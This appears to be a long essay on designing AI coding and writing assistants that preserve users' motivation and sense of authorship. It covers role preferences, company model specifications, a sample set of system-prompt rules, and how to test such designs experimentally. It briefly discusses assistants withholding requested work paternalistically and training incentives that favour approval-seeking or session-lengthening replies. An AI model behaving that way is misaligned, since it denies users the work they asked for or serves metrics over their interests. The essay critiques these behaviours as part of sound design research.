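Programmers also differ in which part of the work they like. In pair programming, the pilot writes the code while the navigator reviews it and thinks ahead. An AI agent that writes the code effectively makes every programmer a navigator, including those who prefer to be the pilot.

*Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (Valovy, 2025) studied these preferences through experiments with 200 participants and interviews with 46. It measured personality with the ten-item BFI-10 questionnaire and motivation with the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, an established questionnaire of the kind missing from Cassee and colleagues' study. Valovy expected people who are open to new experiences to prefer being the pilot, outgoing and agreeable people to prefer navigating, and anxious or introverted people to prefer working alone. The research began with pairs of people and later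 added AI as a co-pilot, co-navigator or agent.

Valovy reports that matching roles to personality raised intrinsic motivation by an average of 23% among professionals and by up to 65% among undergraduates. The 65% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show that students gained more on average.

An assistant shouldn't give its users personality tests on this basis. The BFI-10 has only two questions for each trait, and many people would object to software that profiled them. The assistant could get more useful information by asking users which parts of the project they want to write.

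### Four choices for the designer

When programmers care about the work, they should write the first version of the specification, even if it is only five lines. The agent can then ask about cases the specification leaves open. Pinto and colleagues similarly suggest that students in courses commit a draft before any agent edits it. Writing the specification first ensures that the programmer makes the main decisions, but it probably won't make the code feel like their own, since Gero and colleagues found that people felt little ownership of an AI draft based on their own outline. The agent should also point out when the code departs from the specification, because only about half of Pinto and colleagues' students thought they had noticed this themselves.

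The agent's changes need to be small enough for the programmer to read. The median project in that course had 11,115 lines, and the typical student spent eight hours on the assignment. To read all of it, a student would have had to read 23 lines a minute for all eight hours. But smaller changes interrupt the programmer more often, and Mali and colleagues' respondents already switched tasks more and concentrated less with AI. The agent could hold finished changes until a natural break in the programmer's work.

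An explanation is most useful when it covers a decision the programmer might have made differently. Models often present only one solution, so the agent could name the one or two choices that mattered and the alternatives it rejected. When a choice affects the software's users, the agent should ask the programmer before writing the code. Long commentary on every line would probably go unread, since the developers who learned most from explanations in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had asked for them.

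Finally, programmers should be able to reserve parts of the project for themselves, and the agent should not edit those files. Many people would probably reserve the core of a new feature and hand over tests and documentation. But tests also check the agent's work, so the programmer should decide what the tests need to verify. One team that Pinto and colleagues studied had 13,000 generated tests, none of which tested the application.

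### One feature request, two workflows

Hana maintains the booking system for a climbing gym. The manager asks her for a waiting list, because classes keep filling up.

In the first workflow, Hana types, "Add a waiting list for full classes." The agent writes a specification, edits 23 files, adds tests and submits 1,400 lines. In her browser, she joins the waiting list for a full class, cancels someone else's booking and sees her name move up. The feature works, so she accepts the code. The next week a customer complains that the gym charged him at 6:40 for a class at 7:00, while he was asleep. The agent had written the code to give an open place to the first person in line automatically. Hana doesn't know where that rule is in the code, so she asks the agent to change it.

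In the second workflow, Hana starts by describing what she wants in a few lines: "When a place opens up, offer it to the first person on the list. They have two hours to accept. Don't charge anyone until they do." The agent asks what should happen if the class starts in less than two hours. She hadn't thought of that, and decides to offer the place to everyone at once. The agent then proposes three changes, one each for the stored list, the rule for offering places and the emails. She chooses to write the rule herself because it is the interesting part, and does so in about 40 lines.

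| Decision | First workflow | Second workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask for the feature | Hana | Hana |
| Who gets a free place, and when they pay | Agent | Hana, in the specification |
| What happens just before a class | Agent | Hana, after the agent's question |
| How to divide the work | Agent | Hana, by editing the agent's plan |
| How to write the rule | Agent | Hana |
| What happens if two people accept at once | Agent, without mentioning it | Hana, from two options the agent explains |
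| Which cases the tests must cover | Agent | Hana lists them, and the agent writes the tests |
| Whether to accept the code | Hana, once, after trying it | Hana, for each change, after reading it |

Hana makes two decisions in the first workflow and eight in the second. With the second, she writes the part she enjoys and will know where to look when a customer complains. No experiment has compared these workflows, and the second might take her an afternoon, while the first takes 20 minutes. For a prototype she plans to throw away, the first is clearly better. She may also have to use the first if the manager wants the waiting list by lunchtime, however well the tool supports the second. The students in Victoria had the same problem until their teachers moved the deadlines.

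## Writing these choices into an assistant's instructions

Hana could ask for the second workflow, but she would have to remember to ask every time, and many programmers would never think of it. They will get it only if someone else sets it up.

### Where a behaviour comes from

| Place | Who controls it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that makes the model | Every product built on the model, unless later instructions change the behaviour |
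| Published specification | The same company | Future training, and what the public can expect |
| System prompt | The company that builds the product | Every conversation in that product |
| User's settings | The user | That person's own conversations |

When a model gives Leila a finished formula and its instructions don't mention hints, that behavior comes from training. A published specification, which describes how a company wants its models to behave, also works mostly through training. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of OpenAI's specification, which was meant partly as guidelines for the people whose ratings help train the models.

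A system prompt is text that a company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. An online bookkeeping school could write "start with a hint" there without retraining the model. Users can add their own standing instructions or type "skip the hints".

The companies that make models also decide who can overrule whom. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lets businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic's model, change its defaults within Anthropic's policies and stop users from changing certain behaviours, such as the language it replies in. The bookkeeping school could therefore make its hints compulsory.

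OpenAI's arrangement is similar, but its Model Spec also distinguishes stronger from weaker defaults. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can override a "user-level" principle by saying so, whereas context alone can override a "guideline". If giving hints were a guideline, Leila might get the answer just by saying "my boss needs this in five minutes". If it were a user-level principle, she might have to ask for the answer outright.

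### Agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It wants models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The changes include a new principle on helping users understand and decide for themselves, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

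OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation, and its passages on this are the most relevant to delegation. It rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also rejects one that privately works out what a person really wants and acts on that, which it says risks "paternalism or worse". If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise the possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, an assistant could tell Paul that an interviewer may ask about his cover letter, and then write the letter.

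The definition of agency leaves open how much of the work the assistant should do, because writing Paul's letter for him and coaching him to write it both strengthen his ability to act. A finished letter lets him apply for a job he would otherwise have skipped, and coaching would let him write the next letter himself.

Examples could settle such questions, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have "overdetermined answers" and so give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email is arguably one of these, since hardly anyone would object to a short warning. A harder case would be a user who asks for a tenth cover letter and has never mentioned wanting to get better at writing them.

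### Dependence in Claude's constitution

Askell and colleagues come closer to addressing authorship. They write that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so Claude shouldn't make substantive edits. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to do it the user's way.

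The constitution's test for dependence is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and that is fine. That changes if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude "can reasonably infer" that the dependence isn't in their interest. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid encouraging people to use it more than is good for them, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is.

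The first of those conditions is easy to apply because it depends on what the user has said. Inferring what a user wants is much harder. Paul's request for ten letters doesn't show whether he minds having them written for him. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules, so they leave Claude to decide how much evidence it needs. They are just as worried about unhelpfulness, which they write is "never trivially 'safe'". A model that follows the constitution would probably write all ten letters, and might ask at some point whether Paul would like to write one himself.

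Both companies focus on people's decisions, abilities and long-term interests. A person can keep all of these and still feel that a story isn't theirs, so a designer who cares about the sense of authorship will need to address it explicitly in the instructions.

### How well models follow their instructions

Both companies admit that their models fall short. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and colleagues say much the same of Claude. In February 2025 OpenAI described a set of difficult prompts for testing how well models follow each principle. Early results showed improvement but left a lot of room for more. These were the company's own tests of an older Spec, so they are weak evidence about how current models handle agency.

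In Naveed and Fain's flattery experiment, a system prompt telling the assistant to put accuracy first removed roughly two-thirds of its usual bias towards writing that users said they liked. Instructions to give hints might work equally well or much worse, but a designer should expect some of the assistant's usual behaviour to remain.

### Why approval favours finished answers

The habit may come partly from how companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message. A second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training pushes the assistant towards replies this model scores highly.

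Suppose a rater compares a corrected formula for Leila's March total with a hint about where to look. The formula solves the problem, while the hint looks unfinished, but the rater never finds out whether Leila could fix the April formula by herself. A thumbs-up button in the product has the same weakness, because she presses it within seconds. Similarly, in the experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues, people who copied an AI's answer became less satisfied only in the next task.

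Other product measures could have the opposite effect. If a company counts messages or minutes, an assistant that asks questions will score higher than one that gives answers, whether or not users learn anything. A team might add questions to help users, then keep the questions because they make sessions longer.

This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of what training did to any particular model. Companies can also correct for these incentives by telling raters to prefer a hint when the user is in a lesson, though the raters would then have to recognise a lesson, often from a single message.

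### The case against holding back

Some people will find this approach paternalistic, and they have a strong case. Paul chose to have his letter written for him. An assistant that answers a clear request by asking what he would like to try first frustrates his need for autonomy, which its designer claims to protect. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to treat people as adults "capable of determining what is good for them".

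Much of what people bring to an assistant is a chore. Nobody has an intrinsic interest in appealing a parking fine, so an assistant can't undermine that interest by writing the appeal. People also have limited effort, and a designer who makes them put it into the appeal may leave them with less for the novel they would rather be writing.

Working from a hint is also harder for some users than others. A fluent writer may need only a few seconds, but someone with dyslexia, or someone writing to a landlord in their third language, may need the whole evening, and the landlord will judge them by the result. Weaker writers also improved most in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, even when they only approved the AI's work. The people who choose defaults tend to write easily and enjoy it, so they are badly placed to judge how hard a blank page is for everyone else. They also rely on experiments that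 report averages, often for people paid to do set exercises, and can't tell from those what a particular user wants from a particular letter.

### How far the reply works

The usual reply is that every assistant has some default, and that defaulting to hints doesn't force them on anyone, because users can turn them off in a few words.

Users may also welcome some limits once they think about it. Some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment regretted how little attention they had paid. Such people might well choose an assistant that held back a little. Both companies allow for this in their documents, since they consider what a person would want on reflection.

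But the first part of the reply partly undermines itself. Designers care about defaults because people tend to keep them, so they can't also expect everyone who dislikes a default to switch it off. The people who keep it may include those it suits least, since a user who already feels stupid may not want to type "just give me the answer". The reply fails entirely where a company has locked the setting.

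Appeals to reflection have a different problem because the designer, rather than the user, usually does the reflecting. Even after a chance to compare, most people in Baumler and colleagues' experiment preferred editing an AI draft to writing unaided, including for texts like wedding vows. They may have been wrong about what they would want at the wedding, but an assistant that overruled them would be treating a prediction about the user as the user's decision, which OpenAI warns against.

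So the reply justifies holding back when the user has asked for that or agreed to it, and asking a quick question when there are mixed signs about what the user wants. It doesn't justify withholding finished work from someone who has clearly requested it.

### A short set of rules

A designer could put the following in a system prompt for a general-purpose assistant.

1. Do what the user asks, completely, and don't remark on what they could have learned by doing it themselves. *Exception:* follow rule 3 if they have said they want to learn or to do the work.
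2. When the user shares their own work, change only what they asked you to change. Mention other problems and leave them alone. *Exception:* correct spelling and grammar if they have agreed to that.
3. When the user wants to learn or to do the work, start with one hint or one question. *Exception:* give the answer as soon as they ask for it, and offer it after three hints that haven't helped.
4. When the work looks personal or like practice, and the request leaves open what kind of help they want, ask once and remember the answer for that project. *Exception:* don't ask if the task is routine or the deadline is close.
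5. If you think the user may regret a choice, say so once, give the reason, and then do as they decide. *Exception:* the limits on harmful requests still apply.
6. If the user asks about these rules, explain them and how to change them. *Exception:* if the product doesn't allow a change, tell them that instead.

Rule 2 follows the constitution's examples of the essay and the bugs, and Rule 5 resembles OpenAI's treatment of the angry email. Rule 4 is the weakest because the assistant has to guess what is personal, so it will sometimes ask a question that the user finds silly.

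The system prompt is a better place for these rules than training. Askell and colleagues warn that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour can change its character more broadly. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help might come to prioritize protecting itself over helping the person. A model trained always to give hints could similarly learn to withhold things. A rule in a system prompt affects only one product, and the company can delete it quickly. Including a reason with each rule may also help the model handle cases the rule doesn't cover.

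### The rules on three requests

Leila types, "Tell the dairy we need 12 litres less on Thursday, we're closing at noon." The assistant follows the first rule and writes the full email. Because the message is routine, it doesn't ask how involved she wants to be. If she had asked it to tell the dairy that they were useless and she was leaving, it would have pointed out once that she still needs milk on Friday, then written the email as she asked.

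Tomasz, who writes ghost stories for fun, pastes in two pages and says, "Help me finish this, I'm stuck." He could want an ending, or he could want help getting unstuck. The two pages suggest that he likes writing, so the assistant asks, "Shall I write the ending, or suggest a few ways it could go?" He asks for suggestions, and the assistant gives him three, each one line long and using the locked drawer from his first page. He writes the ending himself, and the assistant leaves his sentence fragments alone. If he had said he only wanted something to read to his niece on Saturday, the assistant would have written the whole ending.

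Sadia, a first-year biology student, pastes in an exercise, "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list," and adds that it's due at midnight. The exercise is clearly practice, so the assistant should ask what help she wants, but under the exception for close deadlines, it wouldn't. Nearly all homework has a deadline, so that exception would cancel the rule about asking in the cases where it matters most. The designer should limit the exception to tasks that aren't practice.

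With that change, the assistant asks whether she wants hints or the finished function, and gives her whichever she chooses. The first hint could be the question "In the list 7, 7, 5, is the second-largest number 7 or 5?", which she has to answer before she can start writing the function.

Many teachers would object to that, and the rules don't adequately address their objection, because the rules protect the student's choice without accounting for the school's reasons for setting the exercise. Sadia may never program again after this course, and could reasonably endorse spending the night on her genetics exam rather than on the exercise, so copying could be in her interest even if someone applying the constitution might infer otherwise. A general-purpose assistant can't tell whether it is, but her university knows more about why she is taking the course. It could build its own assistant,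 require hints in the system prompt and prevent students from turning them off. Under the sixth rule, the assistant would tell her about this restriction. She could still paste the exercise into another assistant, so the restriction would work mainly for students who already half wanted it.

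## Testing whether the design works

If Sadia's university makes hints compulsory, it won't be able to tell from the pass rate alone whether the hints helped. Students might try harder at difficult exercises, or they might do the same work and enjoy it less. To find out, the university would have to give some students hints and others finished functions, then compare what they did and how they felt about it.

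### Measuring interest and the three needs

Psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation with the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a set of 45 statements that people rate from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true") after an activity. The statements form seven scales, but according to *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), only the interest and enjoyment scale measures intrinsic motivation. That scale includes "This activity was fun to do" and "I thought this was a boring activity". The evaluator subtracts the rating of each negative statement from 8 and averages the results with the other ratings. On these two statements, a student who answers 6 for fun and 3 for boring scores 5.5.

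Researchers often replace "this activity" in scale items with the name of the task, which is especially important when an assistant does part of it. A student who pasted in a finished function might call the activity fun because she enjoyed chatting with the assistant, but "Writing the function was fun" is harder to misread. However, EdInstruments' *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory* cautions that scores describe motivation for one activity, not lasting motivation, and ratings of interest often correlate with behaviour at only about 0.4.

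The inventory also has scales related to the three needs. The competence statements, such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity", would suit a test of hints. The choice scale is less useful in a compulsory course, where most students will agree with "I did this activity because I had to" whatever the assistant does. The relatedness statements, such as "I feel close to this person", make little sense when applied to software, so the university should ask about classmates and tutors instead.

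Some need-satisfaction scales concern life as a whole. UC Santa Cruz's *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory* shares its title with a questionnaire about specific activities, but it includes statements such as "I feel pressured in my life". A week of AI hints would hardly change people's answers to these, so evaluators should check a scale's statements as well as its title. Need-satisfaction scales also don't show who did the work, since someone who freely chose to delegate it can report high autonomy.

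### Measuring ownership

Zhang and colleagues measured ownership by asking people how much ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection they felt, then averaging the answers. People with the same average can feel very differently about their work. A programmer who answers 2, 7, 2 and 1 gets the same score of 3 as one who answers 3 to every question, but the first feels responsible for code she barely feels is hers, while the second feels mildly attached to the code in every way.

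Scales with similar names can also measure different things. *The New Social Image* (2026) used a workplace questionnaire on psychological ownership that asks about things like reluctance to share information and feeling at home in one's job, so it would reveal little about whether a paragraph feels like one's own. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) has a more suitable grid, on which people rate ownership, control and authorship separately for aspects of the work such as the idea and the style. The ratings run from 1 (diminished) through 3 (preserved) to 5 (augmented), so people have to compare their experience with how they imagine the work would have felt without AI.

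The most detailed instrument comes from Polimetla, Gero and Glassman, in *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*. It has nine questions in three groups.

| Group | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Person | How far the work expresses their values and identity, how often it is on their mind, and how much recognition they get for it |
| Process | Their control over creative decisions, how intentional those decisions were, and their effort |
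| System | How closely they worked on the physical product, how closely they worked on the concept, and how independent they were |

Polimetla and colleagues had 21 creative professionals rate one project that felt strongly their own and one that didn't. All nine ratings were higher for the first project, but the professionals had picked the projects for that contrast. The instrument can therefore detect a large, known difference, and nobody knows yet whether it would detect the effect of a small change to an assistant. Polimetla and colleagues recommend reporting the nine ratings separately instead of combining them into a single score. The question about recognition only makes sense once other people have seen the work.

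None of these instruments records whom people would publicly name as the author. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* recommends measuring claims of authorship alongside ownership, because the two can differ.

### Recording what people do

Deci's free-choice measure still works in a classroom. After an exercise, the university could offer an optional programming puzzle and a few videos, and record how long students spend on the puzzle. Online participants are harder to test this way, because most of them will leave as soon as they have earned their pay.

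In *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*, Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) registered a trial that avoids this problem. Participants design a book cover with either another person or ChatGPT, then choose between a similar creative task and a dull, repetitive one. The researchers vary the length of the dull task. Someone who chooses to design another cover even when the dull task is much shorter presumably likes designing covers. The trial is due to end in January 2029.

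People can also spend free-choice time on a task because they pressure themselves to, so *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* advises trusting that time as a measure of intrinsic motivation only if people who spend longer on the task also report more interest in it.

Skip rates are easier to collect, but a student who has given up can type any number instead of pressing "skip". In their reading experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. An evaluator should also record time and attempts on each problem, and test people's skill beforehand, because they skip more when problems are too hard for them.

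An editor can automatically log the share of text that the user wrote, but this share doesn't measure how much the AI influenced the writer or how the writer feels about the text. Zhang and colleagues point out that their log misses any idea that a writer reads in a suggestion and then puts in their own words. The log also undercounts suggestions that writers accept and then heavily rewrite.

### A test of the hints

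The university could run its test in six steps.

1. It chooses one behaviour to vary. For one group of students, the assistant replies to each exercise with a hint, and for another group it replies with the finished function. The tone and speed stay the same.
2. It holds the model constant. Both versions run on the same model, with no updates during the test. Staff read a sample of conversations to check that the hint version really gives hints.
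3. It assigns students at random. If students could choose, the keenest might pick the hints.
4. It includes a group without AI. Otherwise, if students with hints do better than students with answers, nobody can tell whether the hints helped or the answers did harm. The group without AI could get the assistant later in the term.
5. It measures students during use and after removal. Everyone starts with an unaided exercise as a baseline. While the assistant is available, students rate their interest and ownership. They then solve new exercises alone, and the university records skips, time and correct answers.
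6. It follows up weeks later with more unaided exercises and an optional one that carries no marks.

Exercises given after the AI is removed have to be new to test learning. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI harmed performance afterward, and participants with less education did modestly better. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so the paper describes the result as "carry over" rather than learning.

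The university should also name its main outcome before it starts. With ten unrelated measures and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

### How such tests go wrong

If everyone does the tasks in the same order, an effect of practice can look like an effect of AI. This may have happened in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, where the unaided story always came first. Rotating the order usually solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues rotated their three tasks, but this couldn't fully solve it because the task without AI was always an email. Using a separate group for each condition is safer when one task may affect how people experience the next, as when unaided writing feels tedious after copying and pasting.

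Unequal dropout between groups can create a difference in results or hide one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. Pay probably explains much of this gap, because the bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group. If lonely people were the most likely to drop out, the one-day group would look less lonely than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout and got similar results, but an adjustment can only use what researchers know about the people who left.

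Users also choose how they use the AI, even in a randomised trial. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who asked for hints skipped less than people who asked for answers, but the hints may not explain the difference because people chose which to ask for. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviewed the evidence on learning and found three experiments that randomly assigned the kind of help. None randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. If the university can't control the help directly, it could encourage a random half of the students to ask for hints, then compare everyone it encouraged with everyone it didn't.

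Imagined scenarios have a different weakness. Participants in *The New Social Image* watched videos of work situations involving an AI and rated how well they could imagine themselves there. A high rating shows that the video was vivid, but people might still react differently at work. Sadia, for example, might expect to hate hints and then feel proud of the function she wrote with them.

Short trials can exaggerate an effect because novelty fades, as it did with the warmer personas in Kirk and colleagues' trial. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) describes a four-week study in which people did wall-sits and crunches at home, some after watching an AI-generated video, and reported their performance and motivation every day. Daily reports can reveal a benefit that disappears after the first week, which a single average for the month would hide.

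Finally, satisfaction is a poor measure of motivation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote an email unaided, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI. Their satisfaction with the text averaged about 4.8 out of 7 for the email, 5.4 for the proposal and 5.6 for the cover letter, but they felt less ownership of both texts written with AI. A satisfied writer may still not want to write another cover letter, and the experiment didn't test whether participants did.

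### How many people a test needs

The size of a test depends on the smallest effect it should detect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²,

where d is that smallest effect, in standard deviations. The 1.960 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm in 5% of trials when there is no real difference. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a true difference of size d in 80% of trials. The effects in the table come from Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments.

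| Effect (d) | Where Liu and colleagues found it | People per group | To recruit per group if 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Problems solved, Experiment 1 | 78 | 98 |
| 0.20 | Problems solved, Experiment 2 | 393 | 492 |
| 0.10 | Problems skipped, Experiment 2 | 1,570 | 1,963 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. If Sadia's course has 600 students in three groups of 200, a comparison between two groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.28 or more. Adjusting for scores on a baseline test that correlate at 0.6 with the outcome cuts the required number by 36%, from 393 per group to about 252. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals raises the number, because classmates tend to resemble each other. With classes of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the university would need nearly twice as many students.

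Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 when researchers link students' ordinary use of AI to later unaided tests, which requires thousands of students. Most studies are far smaller. Fan cites a review by Liang and colleagues in which only 21% of 56 studies met minimum requirements for statistical power. At the extreme, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* reports a pilot with two people in the group that got AI help with ideas and two in the group without AI, so one person's unusual result could have reversed the comparison.

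### What a null result on persistence means

The non-significant difference in skipping in Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2 doesn't show that AI left persistence unharmed. An experiment with 308 people in one group and 277 in the other would have only about a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10.

The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.26. The data therefore fit a slight gain in persistence, no effect, or a loss almost as large as the 0.27 in Experiment 1.

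Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With the numbers in Experiment 2, an estimate has to reach about 0.16 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it by at least 60%.

An effect of 0.10 may not matter. In Experiment 2, it amounted to roughly one extra skipped problem for every dozen people, which is trivial in one afternoon but could matter if it grew over a three-year degree. The university should decide in advance how large an effect would change its policy. If that threshold is 0.20, and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12, the university can reasonably conclude that any harm is too small to act on. It couldn't conclude this from an interval of −0.10 to 0.30, because the effect could be above or below 0.20.

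### Studies that last for weeks

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 follow people's motivation or sense of ownership beyond a single session. The table lists some of the most relevant.

| Study | Duration | What the researchers varied | Relevant outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | One session, follow-up after two weeks | Who wrote the goals | Ownership, commitment, action |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks, follow-up two weeks later | Access to AI | Need satisfaction |
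| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warmth of the persona | Engagement, well-being |
| *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* | Four weeks | AI video before exercise | Performance, daily motivation |
| Cassee and colleagues | One semester | Nothing | Surveys, focus groups |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to different kinds of help over weeks of ordinary work and then measured their interest in the work or their sense of ownership of the results. Chi and colleagues come closest on ownership, but their participants got help only once.

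Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence on everyday use. Their participants, who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, had a browser extension block 36 AI service addresses for either one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group also reported more competence and autonomy than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations each.

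The results for competence and autonomy are hard to interpret because neither difference was significant at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these needs may take longer to respond. People might also have felt capable because they had managed two weeks without AI, or the 442 who answered the follow-up might have differed from the 183 who didn't. Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people who relied on it most. It compared having AI with not having it, so it can't show whether an assistant that gives hints is better than one that gives answers.

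Research on learning has longer follow-ups. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than other students on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which most of a gain from AI remained after a week. Researchers could easily add a few questions about interest and an optional task to delayed tests like these.

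### Weighing a mixed result

Suppose the hints raise students' sense of ownership of their code by 0.4 points on a 7-point scale but make the exercises take 10% longer. Combining the two results into a single score requires deciding how much extra time a point of ownership is worth. If a point is worth 30% more time, the 0.4-point gain is worth 12%, and the hints raise the score. At 20% per point, the gain is worth only 8%, and the hints lower it. A reader who sees only the score can't tell that the result depends on this choice.

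It is better to report the two results separately, each with its confidence interval and in terms that people can judge. For example, ten per cent of a 40-minute exercise is four minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' data, ownership ratings of AI-assisted texts had a standard deviation of roughly 1.6, so a gain of 0.4 would be about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen student with hints has about a 57% chance of feeling more ownership than a randomly chosen student without them.

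The university should also check how the results differ between students. An average gain of 0.4 could mean that everyone felt slightly more ownership, or that one student in five gained two points and the rest gained nothing. Students who read English slowly could also account for most of the extra time. If either effect is uneven, the university might keep the hints for some students and make them optional for others.

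The right decision also depends on the work, so the university should set its limits for each use before it sees the data. For programming exercises, it might accept up to 15% more time if ownership rises by at least 0.3 points and unaided scores don't fall. For help with housing forms, it might accept no extra time, since few students want a sense of authorship over a form.
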